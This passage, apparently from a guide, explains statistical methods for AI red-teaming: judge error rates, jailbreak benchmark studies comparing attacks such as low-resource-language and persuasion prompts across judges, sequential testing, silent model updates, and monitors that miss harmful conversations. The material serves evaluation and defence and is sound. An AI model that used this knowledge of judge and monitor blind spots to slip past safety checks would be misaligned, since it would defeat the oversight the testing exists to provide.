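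Stopping at the first flag adds another bias, because a false alarm can end the test before a real failure occurs. Take a scenario with an elicitation probability of 1%, a judge that catches every failure but has a false alarm rate of 1%, and a limit of 100 runs:

- The scenario really fails at least once in 63% of such tests.
- The judge flags at least one run in 87% of them.
- If the team stops at the first flag and people then review it, they confirm a failure in only 44%.

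A team that stops early to save runs should do so only after a person has confirmed a failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) how far a result can depend on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. The first judge was a keyword rule that counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a larger Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The table shows successes out of 150 for three of the attacks.

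| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 144 (96.0%) | 94 (62.7%) | 4 (2.7%) |
| Fictional scenarios | 99 (66.0%) | 0 (0%) | 56 (37.3%) |
| Persuasion | 93 (62.0%) | 10 (6.7%) | 79 (52.7%) |

Attacks in low-resource languages, which have little text for models to learn from, ranked first under the keyword rule and last under the model judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts these answers as successes because they contain no refusal. The classifier scored one attack far higher than the model judge did and the other two far lower, so it was not simply stricter or more lenient.

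Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, the success rate had been zero under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. If the model judge scored all 100 answers to each request, a false alarm rate of 0.7% could have produced the 50% figure even if no answer was harmful. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the success rate at about 42%, which suggests that most of the 50% was real.

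The study did not validate any of its judges against independent human labels, so it is unclear which was right. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the rates vary. The Qwen3 judge also helped to construct some of the attacks, so the results may favour those attacks. The study used three small models and 50 requests, so its percentages are weak evidence about current frontier models.

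### Checking the flags

People should review every flag before it counts as a failure. This takes little time with 10 flags but a lot with 1,370, so many teams have a second, stricter judge filter the flags first. If the second judge wrongly confirmed 5% of 1,370 false alarms, people would have about 68 left to review. However, a real failure is now counted only if both judges flag it. If each judge independently catches 95% of real failures, both will flag only about 90% of them.

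In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Claude models and judged the results in two stages. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five models from different companies reviewed them. An attack counted as successful if at least four of the five agreed. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flags, depending on the attack and the target. Franco treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the panel did not review outputs that the scorer had not flagged.

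The voting rule made a large difference to the success rate. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was 10.4% when one vote was enough, 5.8% when four were required and 1.4% when all five were. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but better when three or more were required. Agreement between models also can't replace human review, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong. Reviewers need to read whole outputs. In a small manual check, Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with refusing, defensive or educational wording, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted.

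A judge can also refer uncertain cases to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets the threshold for doing so to limit the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. When failures are rare, a limit on overall errors is too weak. If 0.25% of outputs are harmful, a judge that labels every output harmless is wrong only 0.25% of the time. The team needs a separate limit on missed failures.

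### Auditing the outputs that passed

To find missed failures, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. The table shows how many missed failures the example campaign's 10,000 outputs could still contain, with 95% confidence, if the sample has no harmful outputs.

| Outputs read | Missed failures still possible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 3,000 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 4 |
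| 9,500 | 0 |

An audit of 300 therefore catches a judge that misses failures often, but it cannot support a bound as low as 0.03%.

The team can get more from its reading by choosing one run at random from each of the 400 scenarios. If all 400 outputs are harmless, the team has 400 independent runs with human labels, which support the 0.75% bound on the average failure rate however poor the judge is. They do not support the same bound on worst-of-25, because nobody has read the other 24 runs from each scenario. Human labels contain errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers checked 90 of their hired labellers' verdicts and agreed with 95%. If people consistently missed 5% of failing scenarios, the bound would rise to 0.79%.

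### Including the judge's uncertainty in the bound

A bound on worst-of-25 still requires an estimate of the judge's sensitivity, and a campaign with no detected failures provides no examples to measure it with. The team can estimate it by mixing in known failures from a weaker model, or from the same model with its safeguards off, without telling the judge which they are. The estimate will be too high if these failures are easier to recognize than those the tested system would produce.

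If the judge flags 40 of 50 known failing scenarios, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but dividing 0.75% by 80% would ignore the uncertainty in that estimate. A simple solution is to split the permitted 5% error equally between the campaign and the judge. At 97.5% confidence, the clean campaign gives an upper bound of 0.92% on the share of scenarios that the judge would flag, and the 40 out of 50 give a sensitivity of at least 66%. Dividing 0.92% by 66% gives a 95% upper bound of 1.4% on the failure rate. If the judge had flagged 400 out of 500, the bound would be 1.2%.

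The method for calculating the sensitivity limit matters when there are few labels. In simulations with 15 yes-or-no scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true rate 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals. For a judge that caught all 15 known failures, the lower Clopper–Pearson limit on its sensitivity at 97.5% confidence is 78%, which would make the campaign's bound 1.2%.

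## Testing continuously without losing the guarantee

The bounds so far assume that the team fixed the number of runs before it started. In practice, teams check the results as they arrive, stop if the results look good and continue if they don't. An ordinary 95% bound can then be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check gives an unsafe model another chance to pass.

### How repeated looks raise the error rate

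A tester who checks a true hypothesis once, at the end, at the 5% level will wrongly reject it 5% of the time. If the tester looks five times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the error rate is about 14%, and with ten looks it is about 19%. Uneven spacing can make it worse. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports 10,000 simulated sequences of 200 fair coin flips, with looks after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips. The usual test wrongly indicated bias in 16.5% of them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who checks continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

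A red team makes this mistake if it recalculates the Clopper–Pearson bound after every run and stops as soon as the bound drops below 1%. In the simplest case, the team extends the 299-run test to 473 runs after one failure. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing. If the team also lets the model pass after 628 runs with two failures, 773 with three or 913 with four, the chance rises to about 12%.

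Stopping early to fail a model does not weaken the guarantee. Checking a clean record often does not weaken it either, provided the team would have stopped and failed the model at the first failure. Under that rule, a model with a 1% failure rate can get a bound below 1% only by passing its first 299 runs, which has a probability of 4.95% however often the team checks. The example campaign therefore keeps its 0.75% bound if the team was following that rule. If the team would have continued after a failure in the hope of a better bound, the campaign needs a sequential method.

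### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control. The tester picks an unacceptable failure rate, say 1%, and a good one, say 0.2%. After each run, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at 0.2% than at 1%, which is the reciprocal of Kaur's likelihood ratio. The model passes when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and fails when it drops to β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted chance of passing a model at 1% and β is the permitted chance of failing one at 0.2%.

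With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limits are 18 and 0.105. A model passes after 360 runs without a failure and fails if two of its first 122 runs fail. Otherwise, the test continues until the ratio reaches one of the limits. The two error rates are approximate because the ratio can jump past a limit.

At either of the two chosen failure rates, no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average than the sequential test. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to an agent that should pass 90% of its tasks, with 80% as the unacceptable level. A fixed test needs about 109 runs, while the sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent does pass 90%. The paper's figure of 34 runs for an agent that has fallen to 80% looks too low, since Wald's formula gives about 54. The test takes longer when the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, because the likelihood ratio then drifts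 little in either direction.

### Planned looks and alpha spending

Clinical trials usually schedule a few looks at the data instead of testing after every patient. Pocock in 1977 and O'Brien and Fleming in 1979 published designs that keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by setting the threshold below 5% at each look. With five looks, Pocock's design tests at about 1.6% each time. The O'Brien-Fleming design requires extreme evidence at the start and tests at about 4.1% at the last look. Lan and DeMets later generalized these designs into alpha spending, in which the team decides beforehand how much of the 5% it may use by each stage of the trial, so the dates of the looks can change.

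A red team can do the same with a 1% limit. It could spend about half of its 5% on the first look and the rest on the second:

- Pass the model after 368 clean runs.
- If exactly one of those runs failed, continue to run 497 and pass the model if there are no more failures.

A model with a 1% failure rate passes this plan 4.99% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the unadjusted version with looks at 299 and 473 runs. Once the team has used the whole 5%, it cannot add another look without losing the guarantee.

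### Building an e-process

An e-process needs no schedule. Take the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1%. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each run, bets against this hypothesis as if the true rate were 0.2%. A clean run multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. A failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

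0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.

If the true rate is higher, the average is below 1. A tester who bets against a true hypothesis therefore cannot expect to make money.

Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee. Suppose many gamblers each start with 1 in a game that offers no profit on average, can't borrow, and stop if they reach 20. If more than one in 20 got there, their winnings alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible in such a game. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. A tester who passes a model when the money reaches 20 can look after every run and stop at any time, and the chance of wrongly passing a model stays at or below 5%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that this control requires neither alpha spending nor a sample size fixed in advance. In the coin simulation above, an e-process made a false rejection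 in 3.1% of sequences.

Reaching 20 takes 373 clean runs, and each failure costs about 200 more:

| Failures so far | Total runs to pass, ordinary bound with the plan fixed in advance | Total runs to pass, e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

The fixed plan of 299 clean runs is itself an e-process, one that bets on a failure rate of zero. Each clean run multiplies the money by 1/0.99, which reaches 20 after 299 runs, but a single failure reduces it to zero. The other e-process needs the 74 extra runs so that a model can still pass after a failure. A model that fails in 0.2% of runs has only a 55% chance of passing the fixed plan. With the e-process that allows failures, it is certain to pass eventually, after about 620 runs on average. For a model that fails in 0.1% of runs, the average is about 470.

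The bet has to suit the model's true failure rate. If that rate is about 0.5%, the bet's gains and losses cancel, and the test may continue for thousands of runs even though the model is well below the limit. A tester who is unsure of the rate can split the starting money between several bets, or adjust the bet as results come in, as long as they set each bet before its run.

### Bounds that hold at every look

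The e-process above tests only whether the failure rate is below 1%. A confidence sequence bounds the rate without a limit chosen in advance. The tester runs a separate e-process against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose e-process has not reached 20. With 95% probability, the true rate is never discarded, however often the tester checks the results.

This freedom makes the upper bound somewhat looser. One common choice spreads the money over all rates according to the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. After 400 clean scenarios, its upper bound is 1.6%, compared with 0.75% for a plan fixed in advance. If the example campaign's 10,000 runs were independent, the bound would be 0.08% instead of 0.03%. A team that had chosen a 1% limit and a bet on a 0.2% rate beforehand would do better than 1.6%, passing the model at the 373rd clean scenario if each scenario is counted once.

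The team should shuffle its scenarios if it might stop early. If it runs all the email scenarios first and the payment scenarios last, the first 373 are not a random sample of the pool, and it should finish the whole set before deciding.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian stopping rules for language model tests. It relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the tester stopped. This is correct for beliefs, but it does not limit how often unsafe models pass. If the prior makes all rates equally likely, a team that stopped when its bound dropped below 1% would pass models at exactly 1% about as often as in the example above.

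### Patching a failure and restarting the count

Teams commonly patch the model after a failure and restart the count from zero, with the same target number of clean runs. This discards the failure along with the earlier clean runs, so it is less strict than it can look. If the patches change nothing and each attempt at a clean streak has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of certifying a bad system. If the true failure rate stays at 1% and the target is 299 clean runs in a row, a team that keeps restarting will certify the model after about 1,900 runs on average.

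The same question arose over software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test meant to show with 99% confidence that such a system fails on at most one in 1,000 demands. This takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. Regulators would not accept a known fault, so any failure meant a repair and a new test. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright show that this is too lenient after an early failure and calculate two alternatives. The table gives the total number of demands, counted from the start of testing, after which the software passes.

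| Failures so far | Rule based on an upper bound | Rule based on a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |

Under the bound rule, the team must be 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the first failure comes on demand 1,200, the repaired software has to handle another 5,435 demands without failing. But if it comes on the last demand, 2,033 more are enough, which is less than half the original test.

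Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule, which requires a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands without a failure. They chose 46 so that both rules start with the same test. After a failure, the next test is always longer than the first. They argue that users care about future failures, and that being 99% sure the failure rate is below 0.1% leaves a 1% chance that it is anywhere above that.

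With a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the prediction rule would require roughly 600 runs in total after one failure and 900 after two. If the patches did nothing, a model with a 1% failure rate would have about a 6% chance of ever passing under this rule. Under the bound rule, it would have about a 12% chance of passing within five attempts, and a higher chance with more attempts.

Neither rule gives credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this by noting that a single fault may account for very little of a system's unreliability. But their calculation assumes that a repair never makes the system worse, and they admit that this is not conservative enough. Retraining a language model can easily change its behavior elsewhere, so the assumption is harder to justify for AI. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference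 Problems*, also predict failure-free operation after observed failures, but they take the worst case over all priors that fit the assessor's partly stated beliefs.

An e-process can also continue across a patch, keeping the fivefold loss from the failure. If it reaches 20, the evidence shows that at least one of the tested versions had a failure rate below 1%. This supports the same conclusion about the latest version only if no patch raised the failure rate, which needs a separate argument.

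### Recent uses in AI evaluation

Red-teamers often decide what to test next based on what they have just seen. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues designed their method for this kind of audit. The auditor searches for a failure mode, defined here as a group that makes up at least 5% of inputs and on which the system scores below a set threshold. One e-process measures the evidence that such a group exists, and another measures the evidence that the auditor's strategy will not find one.

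They first tested the method on science questions, with a simulated system that was weaker in chemistry. An auditor given the location of the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. They then audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and detected the problem with fewer labels than the strategies fixed in advance, except for one that was given the weak categories from the start.

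Passing a system is harder than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has run a preset number of cases, because the auditor might still find a failing group. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed flawed systems because they seldom tested the groups where those systems failed. A pass is evidence about the system only to the extent that the auditor would have found a failure mode if one existed. The 5% group size also makes the method better suited to finding broad weaknesses than rare harms.

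*CELEUS* (2026) describes a sequential method that needs fewer labels to estimate a model's accuracy on a large pool of questions. It uses a smaller model to predict the results, picks the questions where the prediction is least certain, and corrects for having picked them unevenly. To get an interval five percentage points wide on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, it needed 3,242 labels, compared with 8,144 for a standard e-process. Across three benchmarks, the reduction was 54 to 62%. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, updated its grouping of questions during the test without correcting for the changes, and its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time in a simulation, compared with 2.1% for the new method. However, an interval five points wide is far too coarse for rare failures, and the new method assumes that each question has one fixed result, so it does not measure variation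 between runs.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used older models' results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new model, but simple random sampling sometimes did better. If the tester gives some questions a very small chance of selection, the correction for them is very large when they are selected, so the tester has to keep every bet small to avoid ruin.

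The number of separate claims can matter more than the choice of questions. Hait compares one confidence sequence for an overall rate with separate sequences for each of J groups. In a simplified case with equal groups, adding up the separate results makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide, so the test needs at least about J times as many runs. A team that wants a simultaneous guarantee for each of ten harm categories may therefore need ten times as many runs as one that needs only the overall rate. If only the overall rate matters, there are better ways to combine groups. Testing many hypotheses at once also raises the error rate, even if the results are checked only once.

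Some sequential claims are narrower than they may seem. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) describes a method that ranks models by repeating a whole benchmark until one model's lead is certain, but the result applies only to that benchmark's questions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a betting-based rule that stops testing when an upper limit on the probability of still-unseen risks falls below a chosen tolerance.

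### What can change during a test

Anytime validity lets a tester choose when to stop, but it doesn't cover changes to the model during testing. Suppose a model passes 350 runs, and the provider then replaces it with a version that fails in 2% of runs, twice the limit. The e-process stands at 16.7 and will reach its threshold after 23 more clean runs. The new version has a 63% chance of passing all 23.

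Such replacements seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities behind it, which cost about 14 cents a year per model. The results suggested undisclosed changes were widespread, even for models with public weights. The researchers could not independently confirm most of the changes, so they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above a model's running average. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the version described in a provider's compliance documents may not be the one customers use.

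A check of this kind that uses few tokens can run alongside a long red-team campaign. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that a user might want to detect, including fine-tuning, compression to lower numerical precision and a new system prompt. If a check finds a change, the team should start a new count for the new version and keep the old count on record.

The judge can change too. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations, warns that a provider may swap the model behind a judge without notice. The system records the judge's identity, average scores and alert rate for each round and compares them with earlier rounds. A red team can add a more direct check by having the judge score the same set of old outputs every week. If the verdicts shift, the team has to score the earlier runs again before combining them with new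 ones.

The scenario pool also has to stay the same if the claim is about an average failure rate. Adding easy scenarios halfway through lowers the average without making the model safer.

### Detecting a change in live use

After release, the team needs to detect whether the failure rate has risen since testing. An ordinary e-process does this poorly because early clean runs continue to offset later failures. Suppose the accepted rate is 0.2% and the team bets on a rise to 1%. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.992. After 10,000 clean runs, it would take about 50 failures in a row to bring the evidence back to 1.

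Change detection solves this by treating every run as a possible starting point for the evidence. The CUSUM method, which Page introduced in 1954, uses the starting point that gives the most evidence. The team resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, then multiplies by 5 or 0.992 as before. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the evidence from all possible starting points.

A monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee is about how long that takes. If the alarm threshold is A, the average wait for a false alarm is at least A outputs. A team that judges 1,000 outputs a day and accepts one false alarm a month would set A at 30,000. If the failure rate then jumped from 0.2% to 1%, the alarm would sound after roughly 1,300 outputs, or a little over a day. Accepting ten times as many false alarms would make it sound only about 280 outputs sooner.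 But a rise to 0.4% could go unnoticed for a long time, because at that rate the evidence of a rise still tends to shrink. A second monitor with a bet on a smaller rise would help.

Waiting for rare failures is slow, so a team may want to detect other changes in the outputs first. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that learn what has changed as the data arrive. One version uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts and bets on those whose answers seem to be shifting. The researchers tested it on drafts and doctors' edits from an AI system that writes clinical notes, before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The questions also showed that doctors less often had to restructure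 notes or remove redundant text after the update.

Thirty examples from before the change were enough to control false alarms in the experiments, although the mathematical guarantee holds only as that number grows. An alarm shows that the outputs differ, not that they are more dangerous, so it is a reason to run the red-team scenarios again. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) offers a more direct comparison when the old version is still available. Its test gives both versions the same prompts, scores the answers for a chosen behavior and bets that the scores differ by more than a set tolerance.

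Monitors that watch a single conversation instead try to stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it, and their error rates are the shares of conversations they misjudge. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026) found that a simple cutoff on a safety classifier's score, calibrated on labelled examples, did about as well as more complex monitors built on e-processes. One of the e-process monitors exceeded its permitted false alarm rate on a small model's answers to math problems. On red-team conversations, every monitor missed more than a fifth of the harmful cases, which the researchers attribute to a classifier that had not been trained for that task.

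## Testing many risks, attacks and versions at once

Most safety reports contain many results, and these can be misleading by chance in several ways. If a team publishes 20 bounds, at least one may be wrong. If it searches thousands of prompts for failure patterns, it may report patterns that are only noise. If it reports the best of several results, that result may be due to luck. Each problem needs its own correction, and a correction that makes safety claims more cautious can make a search for failures less sensitive.

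### Bounds for several risks

If 20 independent bounds each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below 5% by dividing the 5% equally among the bounds. It works even if the tests share templates or scenarios, because the chance that at least one error occurs is never more than the sum of the individual chances.

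Suppose a team tests eight risk categories, each with a clean campaign of 400 scenarios. Splitting a 5% chance of error equally among the eight bounds allows 0.625% for each, which raises the scenario-level bound from 0.75% to 1 − 0.00625^(1/400), or 1.26%. The increase is modest because the bound for a clean result depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. For m categories with n scenarios each, the bound is about (3.0 + ln m)/n.

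| Categories | Bound for each, 400 clean scenarios | Clean scenarios per category for a 0.75% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 400 |
| 8 | 1.26% | 678 |
| 20 | 1.49% | 800 |
| 100 | 1.88% | 1,015 |

Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and keeps the same guarantee. It uses p-values, which here are the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if the failure rate were exactly at the limit. The team compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Suppose three categories each have a 1% limit, and tests of 450, 380 and 310 scenarios find no failures. Their p-values are 1.1%, 2.2% and 4.4%. Bonferroni's threshold is 1.67% for every category, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%, so all three pass.

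*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compares ten corrections, several of which resample the data to use the overlap between comparisons. These resampling corrections, like the cluster bootstrap, don't help after tests that find no failures.

### When each category needs its own bound

A team with eight clean campaigns can say with 95% confidence, without any correction, that all eight failure rates are at most 0.75%. If even one category failed on more than 0.75% of scenarios, that category would have less than a 5% chance of a clean campaign, so the chance of eight clean campaigns would also be below 5%. Hait applies the same reasoning, known as the intersection–union principle, to claims that a system meets every one of several targets.

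This doesn't contradict the 64% figure. If 20 categories all had failure rates just above 0.75%, at least one would probably show no failures and get a false bound, but all 20 would almost never do so together. The danger is in reading the clean categories separately when others in the same table had failures.

Each category's bound is as high as 1.26% because it must hold whatever happens in the other categories. A bank needs such a bound if it picks the payments category after seeing the table, and so does a developer that releases only the features with clean results. If one category had two failing scenarios, the joint claim would weaken to about 1.6% for all eight, whereas Bonferroni would keep the bound at 1.26% for the seven clean categories and raise it to 2.2% for the other. A customer who named one category before the test can use the ordinary 0.75% bound.

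Pooling all 3,200 scenarios gives a much lower bound, 0.094%, on the average failure rate across the eight categories. But the average would be 0.094% if one category failed on 0.75% of its scenarios and the other seven never failed.

### Searching for failure patterns

A team searching for failures starts by assuming that nothing is wrong, then looks for evidence against that assumption. Suppose the team tests 1,000 possible patterns, such as "the agent leaks files more often when the request is in French", and 50 are real. If it tests at the 5% significance level and has an 80% chance of detecting each real pattern, it will find about 40 real patterns and 48 false ones. The false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported findings that are false, is more than half in this example.

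*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automated searches at Google DeepMind reported false findings. Language models looked for patterns such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English, or an image generator drawing too many cats of one color. The researchers then tried to reproduce each finding with 100 new queries. For search methods that relied on the model's own judgment, they estimated false discovery rates of 40 to 95%. The patterns were mostly harmless, but a red team that asks a model to summarize its failures could face the same problem.

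The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate. The team sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of k/m times the chosen rate. It finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit and reports the first k findings. The table applies a 10% rate to ten possible patterns.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
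|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

Two patterns pass under Bonferroni and five pass under Benjamini–Hochberg. The third pattern misses its own limit but still passes under Benjamini–Hochberg because the fifth meets its limit. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses Benjamini–Hochberg at a 5% false discovery rate across many tests of each model's preferences. The 5% is an average over repetitions of the whole study, so any single list may contain a larger share of false findings.

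### Dependent tests and endless streams

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence. Failure patterns can overlap in more complicated ways, and a searcher often picks the next pattern after seeing the last result. A version called e-BH works under any dependence. It uses e-values, which, like the imaginary money in the betting tests, average at most 1 when there is nothing to find. With K possible patterns and a permitted rate α, the team reports the k patterns with the largest e-values if each e-value is at least K/(αk).

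The proof is short. Each false pattern on a list of k adds 1/k to the false share, and the rule ensures that 1/k is at most α/K times that pattern's e-value. There are at most K false patterns, and each of their e-values averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most α. This holds even if the tests are related, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

Using e-BH means missing some real patterns. With ten patterns and a 10% target for the false discovery rate, a lone finding needs an e-value of 100, but one common conversion turns a p-value of 0.001 into an e-value of 16. Madras and colleagues added e-BH to the automated searches and spent half of each query budget testing the findings with new queries. The false discovery rate fell to about the 10% target, though it was higher on some tasks, and the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average. Their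 own method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by adjusting to the number of patterns actually tested, whereas e-BH requires the team to set an upper limit on that number in advance.

A team that tests new attacks every week has no final list to sort. Online procedures decide on each test as it arrives. In the standard e-value method, e-LOND, test t needs an e-value of at least 1/α_t, where

α_t = δ · γ_t · (D + 1).

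Here δ is the permitted false discovery rate, D is the number of earlier discoveries, and the γ_t are shares, fixed in advance, that sum to at most 1. With δ = 10% and shares of 1/(t(t + 1)), the first test needs an e-value of 20. The hundredth needs 101,000 if there have been no discoveries, but 10,100 after nine. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) proves that its improved versions make every discovery that e-LOND makes and sometimes more. A long run of tests without a discovery still raises the threshold for the next one, which is a poor property for a safety alarm.

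### False alarms and missed dangers

A false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, but a missed danger can reach users. Suppose a team tests 100 families of attacks with 200 independent runs each and considers a failure rate of 0.1% acceptable, but one family's rate has risen to 2%. At the ordinary 5% level, two failures raise an alarm, so the team has a 91% chance of catching the dangerous family and gets about two false alarms elsewhere. With the Bonferroni correction, an alarm requires four failures, and the chance of catching the dangerous family drops to 57%. Benjamini–Hochberg would do little better here, because with only one real problem its limit is usually about as strict.

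A team should therefore use a loose threshold to decide what to investigate, and apply the strict correction only to the patterns it reports as established. A harmful output that people have confirmed needs no such correction, since it happened regardless of how many prompts the team tried.

Controlling the false discovery rate is too lenient for safety claims. At a 5% rate, a list of 100 approved categories could include, on average, five that should have failed. If one wrong approval could be catastrophic, the team should control the family-wise error rate instead.

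### The best of 50 attacks

Even a single reported number can mislead if it was selected as the highest of many results. Suppose 50 attacks each truly succeed 1% of the time, and a team runs each 100 times. A given attack has a 1.8% chance of four or more successes, but there is a 60% chance that at least one of the 50 does. The best attack will show a success rate of 3.8% on average, almost four times its true rate. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, and it occurs because the result that looks best is usually one that was lucky.

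The remedy is to rerun the selected attack on fresh samples and report only the new result. In 300 new runs, an attack with a true success rate of 4% would succeed about 12 times, and one with a rate of 1% about three times. If the team tuned the attack on particular scenarios, the rerun also needs new scenarios. Zhou and colleagues point out that results from an adaptive search can't be used to estimate average performance, because the search is designed to find difficult cases.

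Rerunning the best attack found by a search measures how well that attack works, but not how well the search would do if repeated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same attack search three times against an undefended model. The sets of requests on which the searches succeeded had an average correlation of 0.62. Two gradings of identical responses had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement came from the search. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction for randomized experiments. Someone who chooses once needs an unbiased estimate for the chosen option, while someone who will keep choosing needs to know how well the whole procedure performs.

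### Correcting for selection in benchmark scores

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the winner's curse in automated prompt tuning, where a program tries many prompts on a benchmark and keeps the one with the highest score. After tuning, their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a set of questions that the tuner did not use into two halves. It uses one half to weight the prompts, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and measures the weighted average score on the other half. It does this for ten random splits and averages the results. The error bars cover uncertainty in both the selection and the final scores.

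The researchers tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning programs (random search and DSPy) and four budgets. Each row below covers 44 cases. A verdict records whether the tuned model beats the same model with its default prompt. Errors are measured against a reference score, in percentage points.

| Subject and tuner | Error of the winner's score | Error of SIREN | Correct verdicts, winner's score | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
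|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

These numbers probably overstate the winner's curse. The reference score uses SIREN's own weighting rule, which gives almost equal weights at the chosen setting. For example, prompts that score 30% and 25% would get weights of 51% and 49%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and some of the gap may be a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors mix estimation error with differences between reporting rules.

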